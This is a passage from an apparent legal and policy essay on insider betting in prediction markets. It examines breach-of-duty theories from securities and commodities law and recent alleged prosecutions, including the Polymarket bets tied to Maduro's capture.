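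These cases may be unrepresentative. The April rule considered only accounts opened in the week before an event, so it could find only late bets and would have missed a clerk who bought in May. The records do show that a market can be useful before the news, but they don't prove that insiders made it so. Gómez-Cram writes in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that, a day before companies announced their earnings, prediction markets correctly predicted 78 per cent of the results, compared with 62 per cent for Wall Street analysts. Company staff could have contributed to that lead, but so could skilled outsiders.

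### Whether insiders drive others away

These studies show how the winnings are divided, but none tracks whether people stop betting after losing to an insider. In the April draft, skilled traders and market makers took slightly more than 30 per cent of all gains, and lucky winners took most of the rest. The June version puts likely insiders' share at 1.3 per cent. Even if the screen missed nine dollars of insider gains for every one it found, insiders would have taken 13 per cent, less than half of what the skilled traders and market makers took.

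The same seems to be true on Kalshi. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) finds that most participants compete against professional traders and often do worse than they would in traditional gambling. If ordinary bettors leave because they lose money, professionals are a likelier cause than insiders.

Insiders could do more damage than their share of the profits suggests, for two reasons. Their winnings are concentrated in a few kinds of market, so ordinary bettors might abandon contracts on military strikes but keep betting on football. People may also resent losing to a cheat more than losing to an expert, and stay away after reading about one scandal. Researchers could test both by comparing spreads and the number of small traders in similar contracts before and after an insider is exposed.

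## Breach of duty as the wrong

The retired engineer learned the reopening date by watching the bridge, while the clerk learned it because his employer trusted him with a confidential schedule. American law on shares has treated the betrayal of such trust as central to the offence since the Supreme Court rejected a parity rule in *Chiarella*. A trader can betray either the other party to the trade or the source of the information.

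### Why the bettor owes the counterparty nothing

Under the classical theory of insider trading, a director who knows of a secret merger must either reveal it or refrain from trading the company's shares, because he runs the company on the shareholders' behalf. If he buys shares from a shareholder and says nothing, he deceives someone who was entitled to rely on him.

An event contract has no company behind it. The exchange creates a contract when two strangers take opposite sides, and neither manages anything for the other. The person who sold "yes" to the clerk may have been a gambler in another state who had never heard of the construction company. The clerk had no duty to tell that person anything, so his silence was not deception under the classical theory.

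Courts have stretched the theory before. A director who sells shares because of bad news that isn't public may be selling to someone who owns none yet, and judges thought it would be absurd to let him cheat a person who becomes a shareholder through the sale. But that buyer becomes someone the director works for, while the person trading against the clerk never has such a relationship with him.

### O'Hagan and the duty to the source

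James O'Hagan was a partner in the Minneapolis law firm Dorsey & Whitney. The British company Grand Metropolitan hired the firm for a possible takeover of Pillsbury, the food company. O'Hagan did no work on the deal, but he bought Pillsbury shares and call options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. When Grand Metropolitan announced its bid, he sold them for a profit of more than $4.3 million. A jury convicted him on all 57 counts, but an appeals court reversed the convictions and rejected the theory that trading on a source's secrets could be securities fraud.

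In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that trading on misappropriated confidential information could be securities fraud, even though O'Hagan owed no duty to the people who sold to him. He had deceived his firm and its client. This is the misappropriation theory, and it has three parts.

| What the prosecution has to show | O'Hagan | The clerk |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to the source | a partner's duty to his firm and its client | an employee's duty to the construction company |
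| Secret use of the information | he hid his trading from them | he told nobody at work that he was betting |
| A link to the trade | he bought options and shares while the bid was secret | he bought "yes" contracts on the date in the schedule |

A breach of duty alone is not enough, because the statute bans deception and people can be disloyal openly. The Court found deception because such a trader "pretends loyalty to the principal" while secretly profiting from the principal's information. It compared this to embezzlement, in which someone entrusted with another person's money secretly takes it.

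The link between the fraud and the trade was harder to establish, because the source of the information was not a party to the trade. The Court reasoned that the fraud happens when the trader uses the information to buy or sell, not when he learns it. An embezzler who spends stolen cash on shares is different, because his fraud is over before he buys them. According to the SEC Historical Society, the government argued that such information is profitable only if someone trades on it or tips somebody else.

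That reasoning fits the clerk fairly well, because the reopening date was worth nothing to him until somebody offered a contract on it. It also distinguishes him from the burglar, since the clerk's only betrayal was the bet itself. The comparison with share trading therefore gives some support for making his bet a crime.

### People who receive tips

Insiders often pass on information instead of trading on it. In March 1973 a former officer of Equity Funding, which sold life insurance, told the analyst Raymond Dirks that fraud had vastly inflated the company's stated assets. Some employees confirmed this, and Dirks urged a *Wall Street Journal* reporter to write the story, but the reporter declined. Dirks also told clients and investors, including five investment advisers who sold holdings worth more than $16 million. Within two weeks the share price had fallen from $26 to under $15, and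 the company soon went into receivership. The SEC censured Dirks for passing on inside information.

The US Supreme Court cleared Dirks in *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983). It held that receiving a secret from an insider does not by itself create a duty. The recipient takes on a duty only if the insider broke one by disclosing the secret and the recipient knew or should have known it. Courts decide whether the insider broke a duty by asking whether he stood to gain from the disclosure, for example by receiving money, improving a reputation that would bring in future earnings, or making a gift to a relative or friend who trades. Dirks's informants wanted to expose a fraud, so they broke no duty and he took none on. The Court cleared him even though the people who bought his clients' shares got a bad bargain.

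An insider on a prediction market would normally owe a duty to the source of the information rather than to shareholders, but similar reasoning can apply. If the clerk gives the reopening date to his sister so that she can bet, it is much as if he had placed the bet and given her the winnings. If he instead warns a road-safety campaigner that the site manager means to skip the load test and open on time, he gains nothing, and a campaigner who then buys "yes" may be free to keep the winnings. That result is uncomfortable, but a rule against such bets could make people more wary of listening to whistleblowers. The Court had a similar worry about analysts, whose work often involves questioning insiders.

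In a footnote, the Court added that trading on inside information may fall below ethical standards even where the law permits it. The Court was deciding how far a fraud statute reached, not whether all conduct outside it was acceptable.

### How commodities law took over the theory

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the CFTC power to ban any "manipulative or deceptive device" in almost the same words as the securities statute of 1934. The agency used that power to write Rule 180.1. Its explanation of the rule, *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011), records sharp disagreement about insider trading.

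The exchange operator CME Group asked the agency not to adopt the misappropriation theory, and a committee of the American Bar Association wanted it to make clear that the securities ban on insider trading did not apply. But an association of West Virginia fuel sellers and grocers wanted a ban on trading on inside information. The agency chose a position between them. Court decisions on shares would guide but not control it, and traders could go on using nonpublic information they had obtained lawfully. But a trader might break the rule by using nonpublic information in breach of an existing duty, or by getting it through fraud or deception.

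Congress had already ruled out the most direct way to create a parity rule. The same part of the Dodd-Frank Act bars the CFTC from requiring a trader to disclose market-moving information to a counterparty, unless something the trader has said would otherwise be misleading.

Under the 2011 explanation, the duty may come from a law, a rule, an agreement, an understanding "or some other source", which is a very loose list for an offence that can carry a prison sentence. The agency also need not prove that the trade moved the price or harmed anyone in the market, so a case against the clerk could succeed without any evidence about the people who sold to him.

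The first insider case under the rule came four years later. Arya Motazedi traded petrol and crude oil futures for his employer and also controlled two personal accounts. According to the CFTC (2015), over three months in 2013 he arranged at least 34 trades between his employer's account and the personal ones at prices that hurt his employer. At least 12 times, he also placed personal orders ahead of his employer's, known as front running. The settlement required him to repay the company's $216,955.80 loss and pay a $100,000 penalty, and it banned him permanently from trading. *CFTC clamps down on insider trading in derivatives*, an article on Risk.net, describes the case as the agency's first successful one for insider trading in 41 years. In 2016 the CFTC took action against another fuel trader, Ruggles, who had traded on his employer's plans through accounts in his wife's name.

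### The grain company and its employee

These futures cases are a better guide to prediction markets than those about company directors. Futures, like event contracts, have no shareholders, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Commodities law also allows people to trade while knowing much more than others, provided they are entitled to use that information.

In *Thoughts on the Law of Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, written for the crypto investment firm Variant, Barabander gives the example of a trader at the grain company Cargill who learns that the company is about to buy a large amount of wheat. He may buy wheat futures for Cargill before that purchase if that is part of his job, but he is probably guilty of insider trading if he buys them for himself.

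The wrong has little to do with the person on the other side of the trade. Suppose a grain company plans to buy futures on 5 million bushels at about $6 a bushel, and its buying will push the price up by 10 cents. An employee first buys futures on 250,000 bushels for himself and sells them after the rise, making $25,000. If he had made the same trades for the company's account, his counterparties would have been no better off, but the company would have made the $25,000. His orders may also raise the price before the company starts to buy. A rise of a quarter of a cent would cost it $12,500 on 5 million bushels.

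The comparison has two weak points. Motazedi's employer lost money because he traded against it and ahead of it, whereas the clerk's bet did not raise the construction company's costs. The comparison also implies that the construction company could bet on its own bridge. It might have a good reason to, since a builder that faces a penalty for finishing late could buy "no" as insurance. Many people would object to that bet, but mainly because the company decides when the bridge opens, whereas a grain company can influence the price of wheat but can't choose it.

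### The wrong as a broken promise

Barabander thinks the law is simpler than lawyers make it sound, because the classical theory, misappropriation and tippee liability all rest on the idea that the trader deceptively breaks a promise about how to use information. The promise may be explicit, as in a staff handbook, or implied by the job. It need not concern what the trader buys. An employee who learns of a merger at his own company and buys a competitor's shares has still used his employer's secret for himself, although Barabander notes that lawyers dispute *SEC v. Panuwat*, the real case behind this example.

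This account extends easily from dealing in shares to betting on bridges. It also fits Anderson's view that the wrong lies in breaking an undertaking not to trade, and it lets people use what they have learned in their careers. In another of Barabander's examples, a Tesla employee bets on whether demand for electric charging will grow faster than demand for petrol. She may do so if she relies on public data and general expertise rather than Tesla's internal plans.

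The account gives less certain answers when the secret does not belong to a business. Barabander imagines a market at a high school on who will be prom king. The most popular boy in the class tells a friend that he can't come to the prom, and the friend bets. It is unclear whether the friend promised anything, because people often confide in each other without settling what the listener may do with the news. Share law has a partial answer, because an SEC rule from 2000 presumes a duty of trust between spouses, between parents and children, and between siblings. Rule 180.1 has no such provision. Since people can use prediction markets to bet on gossip that no company owns, doubts about whether anyone made a promise are likely to arise more often there than in share trading.

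### Whether this analogy escapes the dilemma

Breach of duty answers the first three of the four questions well. It explains much of what is wrong with the director's trade. The clerk's bet also involves a breach, as do the bets that prosecutors attribute to the soldier and the Google engineer. The retired engineer, the neighbour who saw the road-marking van and the man with the stopwatch betrayed nobody, and prediction markets could go on rewarding people like them even if every clerk stopped betting. The analogy therefore avoids the dilemma, because only some informed bettors betray a trust, and people can betray a trust without trading shares.

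A breach-of-duty rule does not cover every bet that people dislike. George Santos apparently had no source to betray, and the same may be true of an announcer who bets on which words he will say.

Whether the betrayal warrants punishment is much less clear. Employees often break promises to their employers, by taking a second job or leaving without notice, and the usual consequence is dismissal or a lawsuit. Punishing the clerk for the bet requires a reason to treat it differently from these breaches. The Court's comparison with embezzlement is one attempt to supply that reason, but embezzlement deprives the owner of money, while the construction company still has its schedule after the clerk bets.

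### If the source is the victim, what has the market to do with it?

The misappropriation theory treats the construction company as the victim of the clerk's bet. But the people who lost money were those on the other side of the contracts, and the offence does not depend on harm to them. It seems odd for a financial regulator to police a dispute between a company and its employee.

Macey and Enriques want the law to protect the confidence, not the counterparty. They would rely mainly on employers and governments, which know how much harm a leaked secret does. The Supreme Court in *O'Hagan* saw harm to the market as well, and the majority wrote that investors "likely would hesitate to venture their capital" if the law left trading on misappropriated information unchecked. That argument is weaker for a bridge contract, which raises no capital. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the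 theory, which allows a bidder to buy shares on its own secret plans even though investors can lose just as much to that bidder.

*Moral Principle in the Law of Insider Trading* (1999), by Alan Strudler and Eric Orts, instead locates the wrong in deceiving the person on the other side of the trade, which would explain why the losers feel cheated. But on an anonymous exchange the clerk said nothing to anyone, and silence deceives only people who were entitled to be told something. His counterparty might claim to be entitled because the clerk had no right to use the information. In that case the deception depends on the clerk's breach of duty to his employer, and cannot replace that breach as the basis of the wrong. The counterparty might instead point to an exchange's rule against insiders, but then whether the trade was wrong depends on whether the clerk's exchange had such a rule.

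A better reply does not require a victim in the market. Sung Hui Kim, a law professor, argued in *Insider Trading as Private Corruption* (2014) that insider traders, like corrupt officials, use a position of trust for their own gain. A purchasing manager who takes a bribe from a supplier does wrong even if that supplier was the cheapest and the employer lost nothing. Many American states make commercial bribery a crime, so there is precedent for punishing private disloyalty. Kim's argument also seems to cover the site manager, who used her position to win a bet.

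The comparison with bribery is strongest for her, because the bet changed how she did her job. The clerk typed the schedule as carefully as he would have without a bet. He is more like a hotel receptionist who looks up when a famous guest will arrive and sells the time to a photographer. Most people would expect the receptionist to lose her job, but far fewer would expect her to go to prison.

Employers do have something to lose, however. If the construction company could not trust its clerks, it might tell only three senior people the reopening date, and then the painters would turn up on the wrong day. Problems like this affect every employer with a secret that someone might bet on, which gives the community some stake in the matter. They also suggest that the seriousness of an insider bet should depend on how much the secret matters to the employer. A takeover plan may be worth millions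 to the bidder, while the construction company might lose nothing if the bridge date came out early. Courts have recently made a similar distinction in deciding which confidential information counts as property.

### The source can say yes

Suppose the construction company lets staff bet on its projects as a perk. The clerk places the same bet at the same price and takes the same 40 cents a contract from the same people, but he has not deceived his employer. The company's permission has made what might otherwise be a crime into a staff benefit, although the people who lose money to him never agreed to it.

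Under *O'Hagan*, the offence lies in pretending to be loyal to the source of the information, so a person who tells the source that he plans to trade avoids it, even if the source objects. A clerk who emails his manager to say that he will bet that night on the reopening date does not commit this fraud, though he may lose his job and his employer may be able to sue him for the winnings.

Defenders of the theory can answer that an owner's consent often decides whether something is a crime. Someone who drives off in a neighbour's car may be a thief, but not if the neighbour lent it to him, even though the effect on other drivers is the same. Macey and Enriques think that a company should be able to decide who may trade on its information, and Macey has argued for letting companies opt out of the ban on insider trading in shares. Telling the source of the information about a bet matters even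 if the source doesn't consent, because an employer who knows about the bet can try to stop it or publish the date.

This answer is sound, but anyone who gives it can't cite the counterparties' losses as the reason for punishing the clerk. If those losses matter in themselves, an exchange or a legislature has to forbid the bet even if the employer permits it. The answer also assumes that the person giving permission has the right to give it. A builder may share its schedule with anyone it likes, but a colonel can't authorize a soldier to bet on a secret raid, because the colonel has no right to give the secret away.

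### The man who overhears

American law generally lets people trade on a merger plan they happen to overhear. Barabander's example is a diner who sits near two loud investment bankers and has promised them nothing. Similarly, a customer who overhears the clerk in a café and bets on the bridge would escape prosecution, while the clerk could face prosecution for the same bet. Their counterparties lose the same amount, and the customer may know that the date is a secret.

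The best defence of this result is that other people's carelessness should not impose duties on a man who happens to overhear them at lunch. His position is much like that of the neighbour who saw the road-marking van. Most of the finance professionals in Statman's survey found it acceptable to trade on overheard sales figures, so a criminal ban would also surprise many of the people it covered. If the man had tricked the clerk into revealing the date, Rule 180.1 could apply, because it covers information that a trader gets by deception. The rule fits the burglar less well because he deceived nobody, but the law already punishes him for breaking in.

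The defence is weaker when the same secret reaches many people. A clerk who wants his friends to profit can talk loudly in a café where they are sitting, and investigators would struggle to prove that he meant them to hear. Once the price starts to move, people who know nothing about the secret may bet the same way. A law based on duty would not punish most of these bettors, so it cannot guarantee customers a market free of inside information. European law comes closer to doing so for shares because it would often punish a diner who overhears a secret and trades on it, but it does this by treating him like someone who betrayed a trust.

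### Contracts on company events

Some event contracts are close substitutes for shares. A letter to the SEC on the website of Rep. Casten, an Illinois Democrat, lists contracts on Google's quarterly earnings, Coinbase's trading volume, how many restaurants the chain Cava will open and how many cars Tesla will deliver. An employee who has seen Tesla's results early could buy its shares or bet that it will beat the forecasts.

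The bet may be more attractive than the shares. Suppose "yes" costs 60 cents and good results would raise the share price by 5 per cent. An insider with $6,000 could make $300 on the shares, or $4,000 on the contract if enough people were willing to sell contracts at that price. The contract also pays out on exactly what the insider knows, whereas a share can fall on good results because investors had hoped for better.

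Macey and Enriques accept that these contracts may deserve the same scrutiny as shares, because insider bets on them can harm companies much as insider trading in shares does, though they say such contracts are a tiny fraction of the market. They also see a possible benefit. Managers whose whole careers are tied to one company may be too cautious, and a bet against the company could work as insurance.

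The classical theory also fits better, though not perfectly. Tesla's employee owes a duty to Tesla's shareholders, but the person who sold the contract may not be a shareholder. Congress dealt with a similar gap in 1984, when it extended the insider trading ban to options on shares, which people who own no shares also often trade with each other. Barabander adds that courts look at what a trader stands to gain or lose, not whether the instrument is a share or a yes-or-no option.

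The Dodd-Frank Act gave the CFTC authority over most swaps but reserved "security-based swaps" for the SEC. According to Seward & Kissel's *Prediction Markets and the Security Based Swap Question*, these include certain swaps on an event that relates to a single issuer of securities and directly affects its financial statements, condition or obligations. How a contract is classified therefore depends heavily on the word "directly". On a plain reading, the contracts might divide as follows.

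| Contract | Effect on the company's finances | Case for SEC control |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly earnings | the result appears in the financial statements | strong |
| Cars delivered | deliveries bring in revenue, but the contract counts cars | arguable |
| Restaurants opened | openings bring costs now and revenue later | arguable |
| Words spoken on an earnings call | usually none | weak |

The SEC has asserted authority over part of this field but has not settled where that authority ends. In a statement of 28 January 2026 on tokenised securities, which the letter quotes, it said that options on a security, or based on its value, are not swaps and fall under the SEC alone. That could cover a bet on whether a share will close above a certain price. The Block's *SEC Chair Atkins calls prediction markets a 'huge issue'* reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said most prediction markets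 fall under the CFTC but the SEC has "enough authority", and that the answer depends partly on a contract's wording. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026), the CFTC's chairman has told his staff to work out a joint interpretation with the SEC.

If a contract is a security-based swap, prosecutors don't need an analogy with shares to charge an insider who bets on it. The Dodd-Frank Act made such swaps securities, so Rule 10b-5 applies to them directly. Exchanges would also face strict limits on selling them to the public. The exchanges argue that event contracts are swaps in order to escape state gambling laws. But as Bradley's *Is The SEC Entering Fight Over Prediction Market Oversight?* (2026) explains, a contract has to be a swap before it can be a security-based swap, so winning that argument would meet the first condition for SEC control of their contracts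 on company earnings.

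## What American prosecutors have charged and must prove

Prosecutors in *United States v. Van Dyke*, the first American trial for insider trading on a prediction market, have charged a soldier under commodities law and the general law of fraud, but not with any securities offence. Whether each law applies has little to do with whether he betrayed anyone. Commodities law applies only if his contracts were swaps, and the general law of fraud applies only if a secret military plan is a kind of property.

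### The soldier who bet on the raid

On 23 April 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a 38-year-old master sergeant in the Army's Special Forces. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, they allege that he began helping to plan Nicolás Maduro's capture around 8 December 2025 and had signed agreements never to reveal classified information about military operations. He allegedly opened a Polymarket account around 26 December and made about 13 bets, all of them "yes" bets on four things happening by 31 January: American forces would be in Venezuela, Maduro would be out of power, the United States would invade, and President Trump would invoke war powers.

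American forces seized Maduro before dawn on 3 January. Prosecutors say Van Dyke withdrew most of his winnings the same day and sent most of the proceeds through a foreign cryptocurrency vault to a new brokerage account. Three days later, after reports of unusual trading appeared, he allegedly asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming he had lost access to his email.

Published figures for Van Dyke's winnings differ. The indictment says he made about $409,881 on a stake of about $33,934, according to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026). In a parallel civil suit, the CFTC alleges that he made more than $404,000 from a single contract on Maduro's removal, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC’s First Event-Contract Insider Trading Lawsuit Challenged*. The difference presumably comes from his other bets. Macey and Enriques give a figure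 of $485,000 for one Maduro account, which is more than Van Dyke's stake and profit combined (about $444,000). They must have counted differently or had another account in mind. The Justice Department's press release gives the stake as $33,034 and dates his last bet to 26 January, over three weeks after the raid. Both look like errors, since ABC News reports the higher stake and dates his bets from 27 December to 2 January.

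Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. His lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that commodities law does not cover bets on prediction markets and that government secrets are not property under the wire fraud statute (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Judge Margaret Garnett refused and left for trial the question of whether the contracts were swaps. Jury selection began on 7 December 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026).

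### The engineer and the KPMG employee

In May 2026 the authorities arrested Michele Spagnuolo, an information security engineer at Google. They accuse him of using inside information to bet on what people were searching for, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). He allegedly won more than $1.2 million, about three times the soldier's alleged winnings. 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on foreign coverage, names his account as "AlphaRaccoon" and describes bets that the musicians Kendrick Lamar and d4vd would appear in Google's annual list of top searches, which he had allegedly seen before publication.

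The case rests at least partly on the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces. In Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, lawyers at the law firm Akin say they expect the case to help clarify how far the Act applies to trading abroad. Spagnuolo's lawyers told a Manhattan judge that they were considering several defences, according to Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*. On 2 September they moved to dismiss the charges, which is the latest reported step. Spagnuolo says he was only gambling, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

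Less is public about the third case. Tupikova (2026), in *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*, reported on 14 September that an employee of the accounting firm faced charges over bets on companies whose accounts it audits. This case could be the closest of the three to share trading, because auditors may see a company's results before its shareholders do. The Supreme Court also noted in *Dirks* that accountants working for a company may take on duties to its shareholders. If the bets were on clients' earnings, the SEC might also have jurisdiction over the contracts.

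### Five charges for one set of bets

Van Dyke's indictment has five counts. Three of them carry up to 10 years in prison under the Commodity Exchange Act.

| Charge | What it forbids | Must the contract be a swap? | Must the secret be property? | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful use of confidential government information | federal employees trading for themselves on what they learn at work | yes | no | 10 years |
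| Theft of nonpublic government information | anyone trading on federal information they have stolen or misappropriated | yes | no | 10 years |
| Commodities fraud | deceptive schemes, including insider trading | yes | no | 10 years |
| Wire fraud | using deception to obtain money or property | no | yes | 20 years |
| Unlawful monetary transaction | dealing in the proceeds of certain crimes | depends on the underlying crime | depends on the underlying crime | 10 years |

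Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026) explains that the first two offences can in principle also apply to futures and options. Prosecutors, however, call Van Dyke's contracts swaps. An analysis on LexBlog points out that prosecutors could reuse the other three charges against people who trade on a company's secrets.

Prosecutors have charged both commodities offences and wire fraud, so the case could survive the loss of either legal argument. The wire fraud charge could stand even if the contracts were not swaps, and the commodities charges could stand even if the raid plan was not property. The money charge requires at least one underlying crime, so it would fail if all the other charges did.

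### Whether the contracts were swaps

Under the Commodity Exchange Act's very broad definition, an agreement can be a swap if it provides for a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Sidley's *White Collar Defense and Investigations Update* (2026) explains that the first three counts and all the CFTC's claims depend on this definition.

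Everyone agrees that Polymarket's contracts paid out on events, but there is a dispute about how closely an event must be tied to economic life. Read literally, the definition of a swap seems to require only that the event could have an economic effect. The Alder Street contract would then qualify easily, because the café beside the bridge loses customers while the road is shut. But a football match can also affect beer and advertising sales, so the same reading would turn an ordinary bet with a bookmaker into a swap. Congress passed the definition after the 2008 financial crisis, and it would be surprising if it had meant to put most American gambling under a derivatives regulator without saying so.

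A narrower reading would require the event itself to be economic, like a change in interest rates. This reading would leave sports betting to the states, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "potential" and the loose phrase "associated with". It would also exclude many events that businesses might want to insure against, such as a hurricane or a war.

Courts have reached different conclusions in dozens of cases about event contracts, according to *Government insider trading* (Goldstein, Benjamin and Murphy, 2026). On the day prosecutors unsealed Van Dyke's indictment, Wisconsin brought enforcement actions against Kalshi, Polymarket and other companies over sports contracts. The CFTC asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin to block the state, but the court refused because the agency had not shown that it was likely to win.

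Federal appeals courts have also interpreted the definition of a swap, and their rulings became a problem for the prosecution. In October, prosecutors told Judge Garnett that contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic" and are swaps regardless of what two appeals courts have decided, according to Tupikova (2026), in *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*. They argued that the contracts pass even the test set by the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. The phrase "inherently economic" suggests a test that looks at the event itself and not only its possible side effects. The Sixth Circuit's decisions do not bind Judge Garnett, whose Manhattan court is under the Second Circuit.

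The argument has some force. Venezuela exports oil, and the fall of its president could affect oil companies, holders of its debt and businesses subject to sanctions. A hedge fund with Venezuelan bonds could have used the contract to offset a loss. But those are consequences of a military and political event. If they make the capture of a president inherently economic, it is hard to name a large political event that is not, and the narrow test would exclude little except sport and trivia.

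The soldier's case is therefore a good one for the government to start with. Experts quoted in an article on the law firm McKool Smith's website say that choosing it let the government avoid a large open question, because the disputes with the states mostly concern sport and elections. Spagnuolo's case will be harder on this point. A singer's place in a list of searches might help sell a few records, which probably satisfies the literal reading, but hardly anybody would call it an economic event.

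The CFTC has its own interest in the result, because its authority over prediction markets depends on the same definition. In August, Judge Garnett let the agency oppose Van Dyke's motion even though it is not a party to the criminal case, according to Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet*. Van Dyke is making the same argument as the states that want to restrict Polymarket.

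A jury will have to decide whether Van Dyke was trading swaps or gambling. The jurors will apply the judge's definition, so much may depend on how she words it. Their verdict would not bind any other court, but an appeal over the jury instructions could produce a ruling that does.

The requirement determines whether a particular federal statute applies. If the allegations are true, Van Dyke would have used the same secret to take the same money from the same people even if the law had called his contracts wagers. Whether or not prosecutors can prove the requirement is met, the outcome would not establish whether insider bets are harmful or why people who make them deserve prison.

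### The duty and the deception

For the commodities fraud charge, prosecutors must also prove that Van Dyke deceived the government, the source of his information, in a betrayal like the one in *O'Hagan*.

His lawyer, Mark Geragos, says that Van Dyke thought he had done nothing wrong, because the agreements he signed forbade disclosure and he disclosed nothing. Judge Garnett has ruled that his lawyers may not tell jurors that complying with those agreements is a defence to insider trading, though she suggested that this could change if Van Dyke testifies, according to Inquisitr.

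Her ruling makes sense under the misappropriation theory. O'Hagan would have been guilty even if he had told no one about his client's takeover plan, because his crime was using it. But the defence does expose a gap in the view, which Anderson and Barabander share in different forms, that the wrong in insider trading is breaking a promise. If Van Dyke promised only not to disclose the information, and never promised not to profit from it, he may have kept his promise.

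Prosecutors have two ways to close the gap. The easier is to argue that anyone who accepts military secrets also agrees not to use them for private gain, whether or not a form says so. The other is to argue that the bets themselves broke the written promise, which forbade revealing secrets by "conduct" as well as by words. Polymarket publishes its trades, and a stranger who noticed a new account betting more than $30,000 on events in Venezuela before the end of January might have inferred the secret. This second argument is weaker, because a reckless gambler could have placed the same bets.

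For private employees, the written terms will probably matter more. Google may have barred its staff from using its data for personal gain, or only from sharing it. The clerk in the bridge example may have signed nothing. A prosecutor needs a clear rule more when the duty is less obvious from the job itself.

The trader must also have deceived the source of the secret. Van Dyke's alleged lie to Polymarket about his email cannot be the deception that makes the bets fraudulent, because it came after he had won and Polymarket was not the source. The alleged lie may still help to show his state of mind.

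### Use and intent

Van Dyke's lawyers have not conceded that he made the trades, but they have suggested that he could have relied on public information. American warships had been gathering in the Caribbean for months, and many people expected some kind of attack. The CFTC's figures imply that he paid a little over 7 cents for each contract on Maduro's removal. At that price, anyone who put the chance at 15 per cent had good reason to buy.

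The size of the bet makes this less convincing. Someone who put the chance at 15 per cent would have been risking $33,934 on a bet he expected to lose 85 per cent of the time. A person who knew of the plan would have seen far less risk. The timing also matters, because he opened the account less than three weeks after joining the planning. He could still have been a gambler with strong opinions. But if jurors accept that he knew about the raid, they may find it hard to believe that he ignored that knowledge when he bet.

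Prosecutors must then show that Van Dyke acted with a guilty mind. According to the Justice Department, around 14 December he created an email address that was not in his name, about 12 days before he opened his Polymarket account. The department says he switched his cryptocurrency exchange account to that address on 6 January. If he created the address to hide his bets, he expected trouble before he had placed any. But he may have feared army discipline more than criminal prosecution.

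The defence plans to argue that people did not widely regard betting by military personnel as illegal or improper. According to ABC News, prosecutors asked the judge to limit this argument unless Van Dyke can show that he knew of other bets at the time and that they influenced what he thought was allowed. Their request is reasonable, because a custom he had never heard of cannot have misled him. But what soldiers generally believed also bears on whether the law gave them fair notice, which does not depend only on what Van Dyke himself thought.

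The Commodity Exchange Act punishes wilful violations, but a defendant who proves that he did not know of a CFTC rule cannot go to prison for breaking it. This could help someone charged with commodities fraud, which depends on Rule 180.1, but not with the two charges about government information, because Congress wrote those prohibitions into the Act itself. A defendant also cannot escape conviction just because he thought the contract was a bet and not a swap, because prosecutors do not usually have to prove that he knew which statute covered him.

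### When a secret is property

A wire fraud charge avoids the argument about swaps, but the statute covers only schemes to obtain "money or property". Van Dyke won his money from other bettors, whom he told nothing. Prosecutors therefore say that the property he took was the government's confidential information.

The main precedent for treating confidential information as property is *Carpenter v. United States* (1987). R. Foster Winans, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote a column that often moved the prices of the shares it discussed. He told stockbrokers what the column would say and when it would appear, and they traded before it was published. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the convictions for mail and wire fraud. It held that the newspaper's publication schedule and unpublished columns were its property, and that depriving it of their exclusive use was enough for fraud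 even if it lost no money. The justices split evenly on whether the scheme was also securities fraud, so the Court did not adopt the misappropriation theory until *O'Hagan*, ten years later.

The Supreme Court has since read the fraud statutes more strictly, so a soldier's secrets or a clerk's building schedule may not count as property even if a publication schedule does. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), officials had closed lanes on the George Washington Bridge to punish a local mayor. The Court held that they had misused the state's power to regulate traffic, but had not set out to take its property. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), prosecutors accused a builder of rigging the competition for state-funded work in Buffalo, and argued that he had deprived the organisation awarding the work of information it needed to make a good decision. The Court unanimously held that a right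 to such information is not a traditional property interest, so depriving someone of it is not wire fraud. An employer similarly has good reason to want to know that a clerk is betting on its secrets, but after *Ciminelli* a prosecutor cannot treat the clerk's silence as theft and must show that the secrets themselves are property.

The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind the Manhattan court, considered government secrets in *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022). The defendants had learned in advance of changes to the rates the American government pays for health care, and used this information to trade shares in companies the changes would affect. The court held that the information, though very valuable to investors, was not property because it had no economic value to the government agency, which neither sold it nor used it to make money.

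In *United States v. Chastain* (2025), the court applied similar reasoning to a private company. The defendant worked for an online market in NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, and bought NFTs he knew the company was about to feature on its homepage. The court overturned his conviction because the judge's instructions had let jurors treat the choice of NFTs as property without deciding whether it had commercial value to the company. As Goldstein and colleagues explain, a private company's secret now counts as property only if keeping it confidential has economic value.

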